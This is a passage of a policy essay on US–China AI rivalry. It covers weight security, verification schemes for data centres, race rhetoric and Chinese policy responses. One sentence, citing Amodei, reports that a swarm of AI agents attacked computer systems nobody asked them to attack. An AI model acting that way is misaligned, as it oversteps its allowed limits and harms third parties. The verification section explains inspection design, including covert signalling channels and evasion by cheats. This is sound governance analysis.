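In the third row, a drop in trust to 0.70 does no harm. In the fourth, better security makes restraint harder to justify, which is the concern raised in the forum post. The benefit of security in this game comes entirely from preventing the thefts that destroy agreements. Preventing thefts that would let the rival offset the other side's gains works against restraint. The numbers are too arbitrary to show which effect is bigger in the real world, but different actors often commit the two kinds of theft.

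### Inspectors as a security risk

Countries could save enormous sums by agreeing not to build weapons, yet they seldom agree. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace this to a problem with monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that the other side is complying, but greater access also shows them more that would be useful in a war. For example, someone who checks that an army lacks one kind of weapon may find out which kinds it has. Because of this transparency–security tradeoff, the two countries keep arming if no level of access both satisfies the inspecting country and leaves the inspected one safe.

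Inspecting model weights is unusually risky because an inspector who gets a copy has the whole weapon, unlike one who counts missiles.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe judge efforts to control AI itself "doomed to fail". Their earlier work sorted technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more when the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where both problems are severe. They would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that keeps military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or technical watermarks.

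Katzke and Futerman accept all this for AI in general but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be different. It would need data centres large enough for satellites to see, which would make it easy to tell from most civilian work. Nothing in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded, so inspecting it would reveal little about anything else, especially if the government kept its military AI on separate computers. They also think a race would be so dangerous that governments would accept losing a few secrets to avoid one.

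Their answer works if superintelligence comes out of one separate, gigantic project. Vaynman and Volpe expect something more like electricity, a commercially developed technology that spreads into everything. In that case the computers that train next year's commercial model might also train something dangerous, and nobody can inspect one activity without the other. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if algorithms improved or developers could spread training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to become practical enough that a cheating state might split a run needing 100,000 chips among twenty sites of 5,000. Still, the argument about willingness to lose secrets holds even if the one about distinguishability fails.

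Not every agreement needs intrusive checks, either. Adversaries have sometimes settled for very little transparency, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### How to check a data centre without seeing the weights

Engineers have been trying to ease the tradeoff by designing inspections that reveal whether a lab is complying and almost nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the parts would fit together, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed one part in detail. Using these designs together, a Chinese or international body might inspect an American data centre as follows.

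1. The company declares its large groups of chips and what it has run on them. It keeps the full records, including the training code, the data, the weights and intermediate results, on its own premises.
2. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes a *hash* of the traffic, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing the data would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The device sends the inspector only the hashes. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the company a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the company can check that nothing else goes out. The device also overwrites the unused corners of network messages and evens out their timing, because either could hide a signal.
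3. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and demands the records behind them. If the company has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such challenges will expose it with 96 per cent probability.
4. The company sends those records to a separate facility. The inspector supplies and guards the computers there, and so knows that they work honestly. The company controls what leaves the building. The computers rerun random pieces of the training, or of the model's work for customers, to see whether the results match the declaration.
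5. Sensors in the data centre measure power use, which shows roughly how much work the chips did. If the declared work falls well short of that, the company has been running something else.
6. The computers in the separate facility also test the model against the agreed rules, for instance by measuring how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. They report only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

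The last step protects the weights. They run to terabytes, while a verdict takes up almost no space, so the company can block anything bigger than a verdict. This protects a lab's ideas less well, because a training method may fit on one page. Baker and colleagues also warn that confidentiality is harder to keep when people can test a model freely instead of running fixed tests.

Even so, in the fourth step the company's secrets leave its premises and enter a building that its rival partly guards. A lab that cannot protect its weights at home would be foolish to send them there. The case for security first is strongest here, because the cleverest forms of inspection depend on someone already knowing how to guard weights well.

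Nobody has yet built the whole verification system. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, but it would monitor only the outer cables. It could make smuggling out the results of secret work very hard, but it could not directly prevent the work. Checking work by rerunning it is difficult because AI chips do not always give the same answer twice. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways around the technical layers until much more research is done. They cite an Intel tally of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Some of these technologies belong to the same family of tools that verification would use. However, Britain's AI Security Institute has already run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in which such tools allowed confidential safety tests.

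Simpler checks could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, though inspectors are expensive and cannot be everywhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They also suggest limiting how much data a group of, say, 128 chips can exchange with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not usefully join a large training run, and inspectors would never need to look at the code. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology.

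These methods do not involve access to the weights. A treaty that banned only very large training runs could begin with them. It would require labs to keep visitors away from sensitive machines, but not to withstand the best efforts of a major intelligence service.

### Whom the locks have to stop

People who call security a precondition for an agreement seldom say whom the weights must be secured against. Theft by a treaty partner is a different problem from theft by a terrorist group. For the most dangerous models, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats theft by a rival superpower as a concern but argues that a public release could be far worse, because it would give a weapon to people much more likely to use it.

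Verification can partly make up for weak security against a treaty partner. If inspectors can account for what every large cluster in China is doing, China could not use a stolen American model across its economy or army without their noticing. It could still use the model on a small scale, which most of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe are not designed to catch. A terrorist group, by contrast, has signed no treaty and owns no clusters that anyone inspects, so security is almost the only defence against it.

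The thefts that wreck agreements are therefore mostly by countries or groups outside them. RAND's SL3 security level, aimed at criminals and terrorists, would prevent many of these, although stopping a hostile state outside the treaty might require more. Securing American labs would also not protect Chinese weights, and a model stolen from a lab in Hangzhou could ruin an agreement just as badly.

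The precondition becomes very demanding if it instead requires that China itself be unable to steal American weights. RAND thought SL5 impossible in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart say that security against the most capable states could take many years. Governments that waited for it before negotiating would spend those years without an agreement while the models became more dangerous. Barnett and Scher ask whether labs might be too secure for rivals to see what they are doing, so not all supporters of a treaty want the strongest possible security.

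Securing the weights before any agreement poses another difficulty. Scher and Thiergart say that the security would have to be "verifiable by another party", who needs to know that insiders cannot walk out with the weights. A company can harden its own systems, but it cannot meet this condition alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) proposes that rivals develop common standards for securing weights, with ways for a third party to check compliance without gaining access to the weights, much as countries share cryptographic standards but keep their own implementations secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would proceed in stages from present conditions to a full halt. Security could improve along with such an agreement, and a first agreement might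 be about security itself.

A government that has told its public it is securing model weights to defeat China will find it awkward to let Chinese experts confirm that the security works. If it had said the aim was to keep models from terrorists, it could present the experts' visit as part of the plan.

### Models that anyone can download

Published weights are a more basic problem for the claim that security must come first, because nobody has to steal them. If a terrorist can download a model that does what he needs, guarding a slightly better one gains little. Security matters more when the best private models are further ahead of the best public ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that closed models are on average more capable, so there is something to protect, but securing a model helps only until public models catch up with it.

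Suppose that, in the game, 10 points of the 15 per cent risk that a loose model wrecks an agreement come from published models and only 5 from theft. Perfect security would then reduce that risk, *t*, only to 0.10. The threshold at that level is 0.77, so China, at 0.75, would still race.

An agreement that depended on containing dangerous weights would also have to restrict their publication, and Barnett and Scher list restrictions on open models among the measures that countries might coordinate. China would have to give up a good deal, since its companies publish so many models. Restrictions would also work slowly and unevenly. By July 2026 the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises those who depend on such models to keep their own lawfully obtained copies in case governments cut off access. *The Open-Weight Paradox*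 (2026) argues that closing access to open models without other measures only moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

The premise that capable models must not circulate freely thus applies to China's publication of model weights at least as much as to security at American labs. If told that America must secure its weights before any deal, a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask what would happen to the weights his own country gives away, knowing that the answer would involve a concession from Beijing.

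## The case that competitive language is harmless or useful

Some American officials think staying ahead is the way to win a concession from Beijing. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". AFP's *Bessent to CNBC* reported that he described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" but with a very advanced industry. Lawder adds that Bessent doubted there would be talks if China led, and that he meant to write American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world".

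People who hold this view see little reason to avoid race framing. They make four claims, though few of them make all four. The first is that Beijing already assumes it is in a contest, so it learns nothing when Americans say so. The second is that Beijing plans around what the United States can do and discounts what Americans say. The third is that a lead nobody can steal gives Washington leverage. The fourth is that only the prospect of beating China will persuade Congress and the public to pay for serious security.

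### From locking down the labs to pacing the frontier

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which has a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs". He thought American companies were all but handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Algorithmic secrets worried him first, because the labs were then working out the methods that later models would use. He thought weights would matter most once a model could do AI research itself, since a thief could set thousands of copies to work on building something better. He wanted a lead partly for safety, because a lead of a year or two would let a country slow down at the most dangerous moment, which a two-month lead would not. He doubted that a treaty between close rivals would last, because each would be too tempted to break out of it, so he proposed winning first and offering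 China terms afterwards.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more cautious version of this case in three essays in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and grow by making membership attractive. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the coalition could "contain and outcompete" the repressive governments outside.

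He discussed the security of model weights in a different part of the essay, on public safety. There he called for laws requiring AI companies to meet strong security standards, regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and work with the government against "major threat actors". He grouped these requirements with mandatory testing for biological and cyber risks, and compared the whole scheme to aircraft regulation. A Chinese reader would have little reason to object to these proposals.

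By September he was defending the same security measures on other grounds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". But he wanted the slowdown to be "limited by the lead" American companies hold, as quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed by more than that, Amodei wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, taking risks that Americans were avoiding, and could dominate democracies militarily if they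 escaped disaster.

To protect the American lead, Anthropic's CEO would sell China no advanced chips or chip-making machines, act against unauthorised distillation, and "strengthen security at the AI companies". He expected these measures to widen the lead significantly over three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Within three months, he had justified weight security first as a safety rule and then as a way to stay ahead of China.

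In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for moving to set up an incident hotline with Beijing. By then he was again describing his security proposals in terms of domestic regulation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, says the proposals would have companies assess the risks of internal models, because these are as easy to steal as released ones, and would let an agency block any model whose abilities had outpaced its safety and security. Amodei's measures against China were separate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three chip bills that he wants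 Congress to pass. A week after the essay came out, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China.

The September rule gives people who mainly fear accidents a reason to care about the race, because if a spy copied the best American weights, the labs would lose the time they could spend on safety. On this view, weight security protects that time, and an official who talks about the lead is talking about how much time the labs have for safety.

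### What the deterrence model predicts

Competitive language looks prudent under Jervis's deterrence model, which assumes a rival bent on expansion. Such a rival acts when it thinks the defender lacks the strength or the will to resist. It judges will from small things, so a concession on a minor matter may encourage it on a major one. Under this model, a defender should therefore show that it can resist and intends to. The standard example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. The same language looks reckless under the spiral model, in which frightened governments provoke one another. The standard example there is the outbreak of war in 1914.

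Suppose an American official announces: "We are locking down our labs so that China cannot catch up." The models give opposite forecasts.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| How Beijing takes the statement | As a plan to hold China down | As a sign that Washington will defend its lead |
| What Beijing does next | Spends more, hides more, tries harder to steal | Gives up hope of an easy gain and looks for terms |
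| If the official had mentioned only terrorists | Beijing has less to fear and less reason to hurry | Beijing may suspect weakness and press for more, such as chips |

Past events seldom show whether the spiral or the deterrence forecast is right. If a rival does nothing after a threat, the threat may have deterred it, or it may never have planned to act. If China now does something unwelcome, believers in the spiral will blame the threat, and believers in deterrence will say the threat was too weak.

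Jervis advised governments in this position to look for policies that help if they have judged the rival correctly and do little harm if they have not. Securing weights meets that test fairly well. It keeps the weights from an aggressive China and deprives a frightened one only of the chance to steal them. Announcing that the purpose is to keep China behind is a worse choice, since it helps only if the deterrence model holds and does harm if the spiral model does.

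### Whether Beijing needs telling

Those who call competitive language harmless would argue that it can do little damage to a relationship that is already competitive. In a July analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes each government as already viewing AI as "critical to the contest for supremacy". It considers binding agreements probably out of reach for now and proposes that the two countries improve safety separately but in parallel. This arrangement requires so little trust that a few belligerent speeches would probably not wreck it.

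Still, a government that is certain it has a rival may be unsure what a particular proposal from that rival is for. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. According to the same column, Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always remain "under human control" but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese officials therefore have to judge whether each American safety proposal is sincere or a trap. An American who explains both lab security and arms control as ways to preserve the lead makes it easy for them to mistake sincere proposals for traps.

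The claim that Beijing responds to capabilities rather than rhetoric follows an old rule of military planning. Intentions can change quickly and speeches are easy to make, so a careful government prepares for what its rival could do. Chinese priorities fit the rule. When American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans wanted to talk about extreme risks and the Chinese wanted export controls lifted. A Fudan University commentary on the May 2026 summit is hopeful about long-term cooperation, but it also starts its discussion of the issues with advanced chips.

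The reception of Amodei's September essay is a small test, and the result is mixed. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who called the rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". But Xiang's specific complaint was about restrictions on "chips, computing power, and models". Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced its steps towards the hotline, so the criticism did not prevent a modest arrangement between the two governments. Amodei is a company executive, however, and Beijing might take the same words from a president more seriously.

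Securing model weights also complicates the rule that governments plan around capabilities, because a well-guarded lab's capabilities are harder to discover. The less Chinese analysts can learn by other means, the more they must rely on what Americans say about their models and how they plan to use them.

The claim that Beijing ignores American rhetoric is also hard to combine with the deterrence model, because tough language cannot deter a government that ignores it. Someone who considers race framing harmless for this reason would have to defend it by its effects in Washington.

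### What a lead can buy

The leverage argument depends on having a lead, which a country can keep without boasting about it. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration, makes the firmest version of this argument. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and argues that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure from export controls can change its calculations. He does not see the controls as an obstacle to cooperation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as seeking agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. In a post sketching two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also considers efforts to engage China on safety most likely to succeed if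 the United States has defended its advantage in computing power.

The trust game shows how this might work. With the invented payoffs used before, China held back if it was at least two-thirds sure that the United States would too. Suppose a secure American lead means that China would probably lose a mutual race, so that such a race is worth only 1 to it instead of 2. China then holds back when 4*p* ≥ 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1/2. It would be easier to bring into an agreement even if it trusted Washington no more than before.

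The lead has the opposite effect on Washington. If a mutual race is worth 3 to the United States because it would probably win, it holds back only when it is at least 75 per cent sure that China will too, up from 67 per cent. The gain with China could also disappear. If Chinese leaders fear that a country left behind will be dominated for good, restraining alone might be worth −2 to them instead of 0, which would raise their threshold from 50 to 75 per cent, higher than before the lead existed. A lead therefore helps in this game only if Beijing believes that the United States would not use it to dominate a China that had held back, and a speech about decisive advantage undermines that belief.

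Leverage also requires something to offer, such as relief from export controls. Amodei would keep the controls while coordinating with China on safety, and many other supporters of the controls reject trading chips for Chinese safety commitments. Xiang found a contradiction in Amodei saying that pacing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation while also wanting to widen the lead over China. McGuire could reply that pressure works without any offer of relief, by convincing Beijing that it cannot win the race. But the Chinese government has little reason to sign a safety agreement if it expects the controls to continue regardless.

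The history of the talks gives Bessent's claim only weak support. The United States was also ahead in 2024, yet the Geneva meeting achieved little. In May 2026 China had another possible reason to talk. Lawder notes that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, but Chinese officials presumably did, and they may have valued the chips more than they feared the American lead. When Bessent said Americans are "able" to have the discussions because they lead, he may also have meant that Washington feels safe enough to talk. In that case the lead helps by reassuring Americans, not by giving them leverage over China.

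China may instead prefer to wait. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in The Wire China, thinks they have already failed and favours an agreement like those between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. But if Beijing expects to close the gap with the US in two years, it would be foolish to accept terms today that reflect its current disadvantage. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation. Securing model weights does not stop distillation.

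The opposite danger is that Beijing will not wait. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, suggested that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A sprint to catch up would be the milder response. Both responses depend on Beijing believing that the lead will soon be decisive, and Bauschard doubts that anyone has shown it will be. He notes that a country can lead in models and trail in factories, robots or energy, and says what matters is a specific ability that the other side cannot counter. If the lead is too vague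 to frighten China, however, it is also too vague to bargain with.

Amodei wants American companies to use their lead to slow down for safety, which conflicts with Bessent's use of it as leverage to get Beijing to negotiate. If the companies slow down by their whole lead, China will catch up and Washington will lose that leverage. Amodei expects chip controls to rebuild the lead as the companies use it up. If the controls work less well than he hopes, Washington will have to choose between slowing down and keeping its leverage.

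### Money and votes

Of the four claims, only the one about American politics depends on the language itself. Politicians rarely vote for anything as expensive as security at RAND's highest levels to prevent something that has not yet happened, but competition with China has support in both parties. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion article, assumed that legislators on both sides accepted that the country must lead in AI. The 2026 presidential directive that offers the labs help with security rests on the same premise. On this view, an advocate who talks only about terrorists may end up with weaker security, even if the justification is purer.

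Officials have also acted out of fear of criminals. After Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software, the Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks to repair them and planned to do the same with smaller banks, Lawder reports. States have passed AI safety laws without appealing to a race. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. Amodei, whose company supported that law and similar ones in New York and Illinois, wrote in June that both testing and chip controls had "a common-sense appeal across the political spectrum". These examples refute the strong claim that only China gets attention in American politics, but they don't prove that the shared-threat argument could win funding for SL5. Requiring a company to describe its security is much cheaper than providing it, and the banks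 were protecting their own money.

The race argument also builds support for other policies. A legislator who wants to beat China will vote for lab security, but also for chip controls, faster data centre construction and military programmes, and may lose interest in security when it delays a release. Bessent, while promising safety, said he did not want to "stifle innovation".

Competitive language could affect public opinion for longer than any budget lasts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter from a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. The writer concedes that the study concerned the public, not the leaders who negotiate. That distinction matters less in the United States, because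 a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Senators who had told their voters that lab security was for defeating China would have to persuade the same voters to accept a treaty with it.

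## Whether American words or actions have sped up Chinese AI

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Critics of race framing accept that China wants to be strong in AI, but they deny that Beijing has been trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. They fear that American talk of a race will persuade it to start.

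### What Beijing says it wants

The fullest statement of current Chinese policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. Transformer reports that it does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Writing in the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed every country that adopted them but gave none of them permanent rule over the others.

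Chinese spending is consistent with these texts. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts America's historic investment in the most advanced models with China's narrower bets on manufacturing and consumer products. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

But some of this restraint may be because the labs lack the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have too few advanced chips and too little capital to stake everything on ever larger models. If so, they might do so once they had the chips.

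Transformer also points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's AI chips under central control, which a state-led push to AGI would require. That is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against racing in general, because Washington has not centralised its chips either and American companies are racing with private money. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, though Chinese scientists disagree about how to get there. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks a general AI must be able to act in the physical world.

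Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. For a contrary view, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Their conclusion is not fully independent of Transformer's, because they rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn.

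Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about what the Chinese state had committed to by the spring of 2026. Published plans are weaker evidence about what its leaders will want as AI grows more powerful, and a secret programme would not appear in them.

### How far behind China is

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), that the best model with published weights on 3 December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The gap varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI put models with published weights six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

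These figures compare publicly available models, and American companies have stronger ones. In July, according to Brookings, Washington was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. China is therefore probably more than three months behind the best American model.

The gap between American and Chinese models is also weak evidence of whether China has sped up. It would shrink if Chinese researchers worked harder, but also if Chinese companies distilled more American models or American companies held back their best models for safety reasons.

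### Four explanations and what each predicts

Four things might have driven China's AI effort: American talk of a race, tighter security around model weights, American chip controls, and plans that Beijing would have followed anyway. Each would have led China to act at different times and in different ways.

| Possible cause | When Chinese effort should rise | What it should look like |
|---|---|---|
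| Race framing | After prominent American declarations, even without new restrictions | Beijing adopts the American goal: superintelligence, a crash programme, central control of chips |
| Weight security | After American labs tighten their defences | More spying, requests for access, work on whatever abilities the Americans withhold |
| Chip controls | After October 2022, with a smaller rise after earlier sanctions | Money for chip factories, models that need less computing power, retaliation in trade |
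| China's own plans | Steadily, starting before the American measures | AI spread through industry on a timetable set in Beijing |

The 2017 plan supports the last explanation, because in this case the Chinese policy came before the American talk of a race. Transformer dates American fears of an AI race to that plan. Soon after the plan appeared, a consultancy and a think tank compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

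Outside events also influenced Beijing's plans. Self-reliance is an old theme in Chinese politics, but officials' emphasis on it has changed abruptly, and a large study of government newspapers shows when. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who co-wrote the study, explains it in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*. His colleagues collected just under half a million articles on science and technology, starting in 2005, from newspapers run by different parts of the Chinese state, and counted phrases associated with particular worries.

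Phrases about technological security, such as "network security" and "data sovereignty", held roughly steady until late 2013 and then became much more common. Newspapers had begun publishing Edward Snowden's documents on American surveillance that June. Use of phrases about doing without foreign technology, such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance", rose even more sharply in 2018, when the Trump administration threatened to destroy ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, by cutting off its American components. Official policy documents show similar shifts.

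Farrell calls this "correlation, not causation", though the researchers considered one rival explanation, Xi Jinping's rise to power, and found it unconvincing. Both turning points followed the discovery of something the United States had done or could do. That supports those who say Beijing responds to actions, but the researchers did not set out to compare actions with words. They counted Chinese phrases in newspapers and did not track American speeches. The newspapers also do not show how much anyone spent.

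### After the chip controls

The Chinese government had therefore been worrying about chokepoints for four years when the controls of October 2022 arrived. What followed seems largely to fit the chip-control explanation. Besides the chip fund and the limits on mineral exports that Werner listed, Huawei began rebuilding the whole chip supply chain inside China, according to The Cairo Review. Washington added further rounds of controls and in April 2025 banned the sale of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By May, China had responded with bans on critical minerals and rare earths. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a "snowball effect".

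It is harder to say whether the controls sped up Chinese AI, because they can increase effort while reducing results. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the restrictions "at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it". Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that controls still cause costly delays in chipmaking but can no longer determine who leads in AI. A Chinese engineer who responds to the controls by finding a way to train a good model on fewer chips has innovated because of them, but might have built a better model with the same idea and more chips. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which lobbies for the controls, made this point in 2025 when he said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

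DeepSeek released its r1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and more than two years after the first chip controls. Its economical use of chips fits the explanation that the controls sped up Chinese AI, but its founder's ambition to reach AGI had no obvious connection to Washington. Securing model weights is very unlikely to have caused DeepSeek's success, which came before the American government had made much effort to secure the labs. The release did increase talk of a race in Washington, as an event in China had also done in 2017. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said r1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's rules.

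The White House declared an AI race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the Chinese plans that followed offer a rough test of whether such declarations change Chinese goals. The AI+ Initiative, published a month later, would have been an obvious place for a change to appear, but it did not mention AGI. This is weak evidence, because officials must have drafted most of the initiative before July. The Five-Year Plan came eight months after the declaration, which allowed more time for a response. At most, race framing produced the plan's one cautious phrase about general AI, and improvements in AI itself would explain that phrase equally well.

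### Shut out of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos publicly. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model to repair their own systems through Project Glasswing, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

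Of the four events, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of securing a model, but it is an imperfect case because Anthropic was both guarding its weights and deciding whom to serve. It could have kept the weights locked and still let Chinese banks use Mythos to check their software, as it did for organisations elsewhere. A Chinese official angry about Glasswing would therefore be angry about who got access, rather than about the security of the weights.

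The weight-security explanation predicts a request like the think tank's, since people who are shut out ask for access. Brookings treats the Mythos announcement as the turning point in the movement to restart official talks on AI risk, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold them. But a government that had concluded it must race might still agree to talk, if only to learn more. A Chinese decision to build an equivalent of Mythos might take a year to show in a released model, and a decision to steal one might never become public.

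### Chinese locks

Beijing might also respond by copying American security measures, as it has in related fields. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described an intensifying "mirror-image campaign", in which China placed security restrictions on American chips, computers and connected devices much like Washington's restrictions on Chinese ones. That summer Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025) expected the affair to end in bans on government purchases and a harder push for self-sufficiency. Programmable Mutter calls China's export control methods a close copy of what the United States had been doing for years.

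Copying a method does not prove that retaliation is the motive. Medeiros and Polk (2025) argue that Beijing increasingly uses its economic weapons to gain leverage in negotiations, promote innovation at home, and make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

The clearest Chinese measure inside the labs was a warning to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025. The authorities feared that the travellers would give away secrets, or that the Americans would detain one of them, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. The report came about a month after r1 had shown that a Chinese lab had something worth learning. That timing suggests that China began to guard its researchers because it was succeeding, though the fear of detention goes back to an American action.

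Chinese companies have kept giving away the weights of very capable models. In July 2026 Brookings described almost all Chinese models as open, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Companies can have commercial reasons for either choice. Over the past year Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Just Security reports, and developers have built more than 200,000 others on Alibaba's Qwen family. This popularity gives companies a strong reason to keep publishing, but a government that believed in the dominance doctrine would be unlikely to let them. Their continued publishing is some of the best evidence that Beijing had not accepted that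 doctrine by late 2026.

### Where the causes cannot be separated

American officials imposed the chip controls and promoted the race story during the same years, and often the same people did both. Axios reporters who interviewed President Biden's senior advisers came away believing that every move was meant to keep China from winning. Nobody can compare the controls with and without race framing, because they were never in place without it.

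The closest thing to a natural experiment began in late 2025, when the Trump administration allowed some H200 sales to China but kept talking of dominance. If chip controls alone explained China's drive for self-sufficiency, that drive should have eased. It doesn't appear to have, but this does little to show that race rhetoric was the cause. Washington had banned the H20 in April 2025, so Chinese officials had good reason not to rely on the next chip it allowed, whatever the president was saying.

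Some of what looks like a domestic Chinese programme is a delayed response to American actions, because the planners of 2026 had learned from the surveillance exposed in 2013 and the sanctions imposed in 2018.

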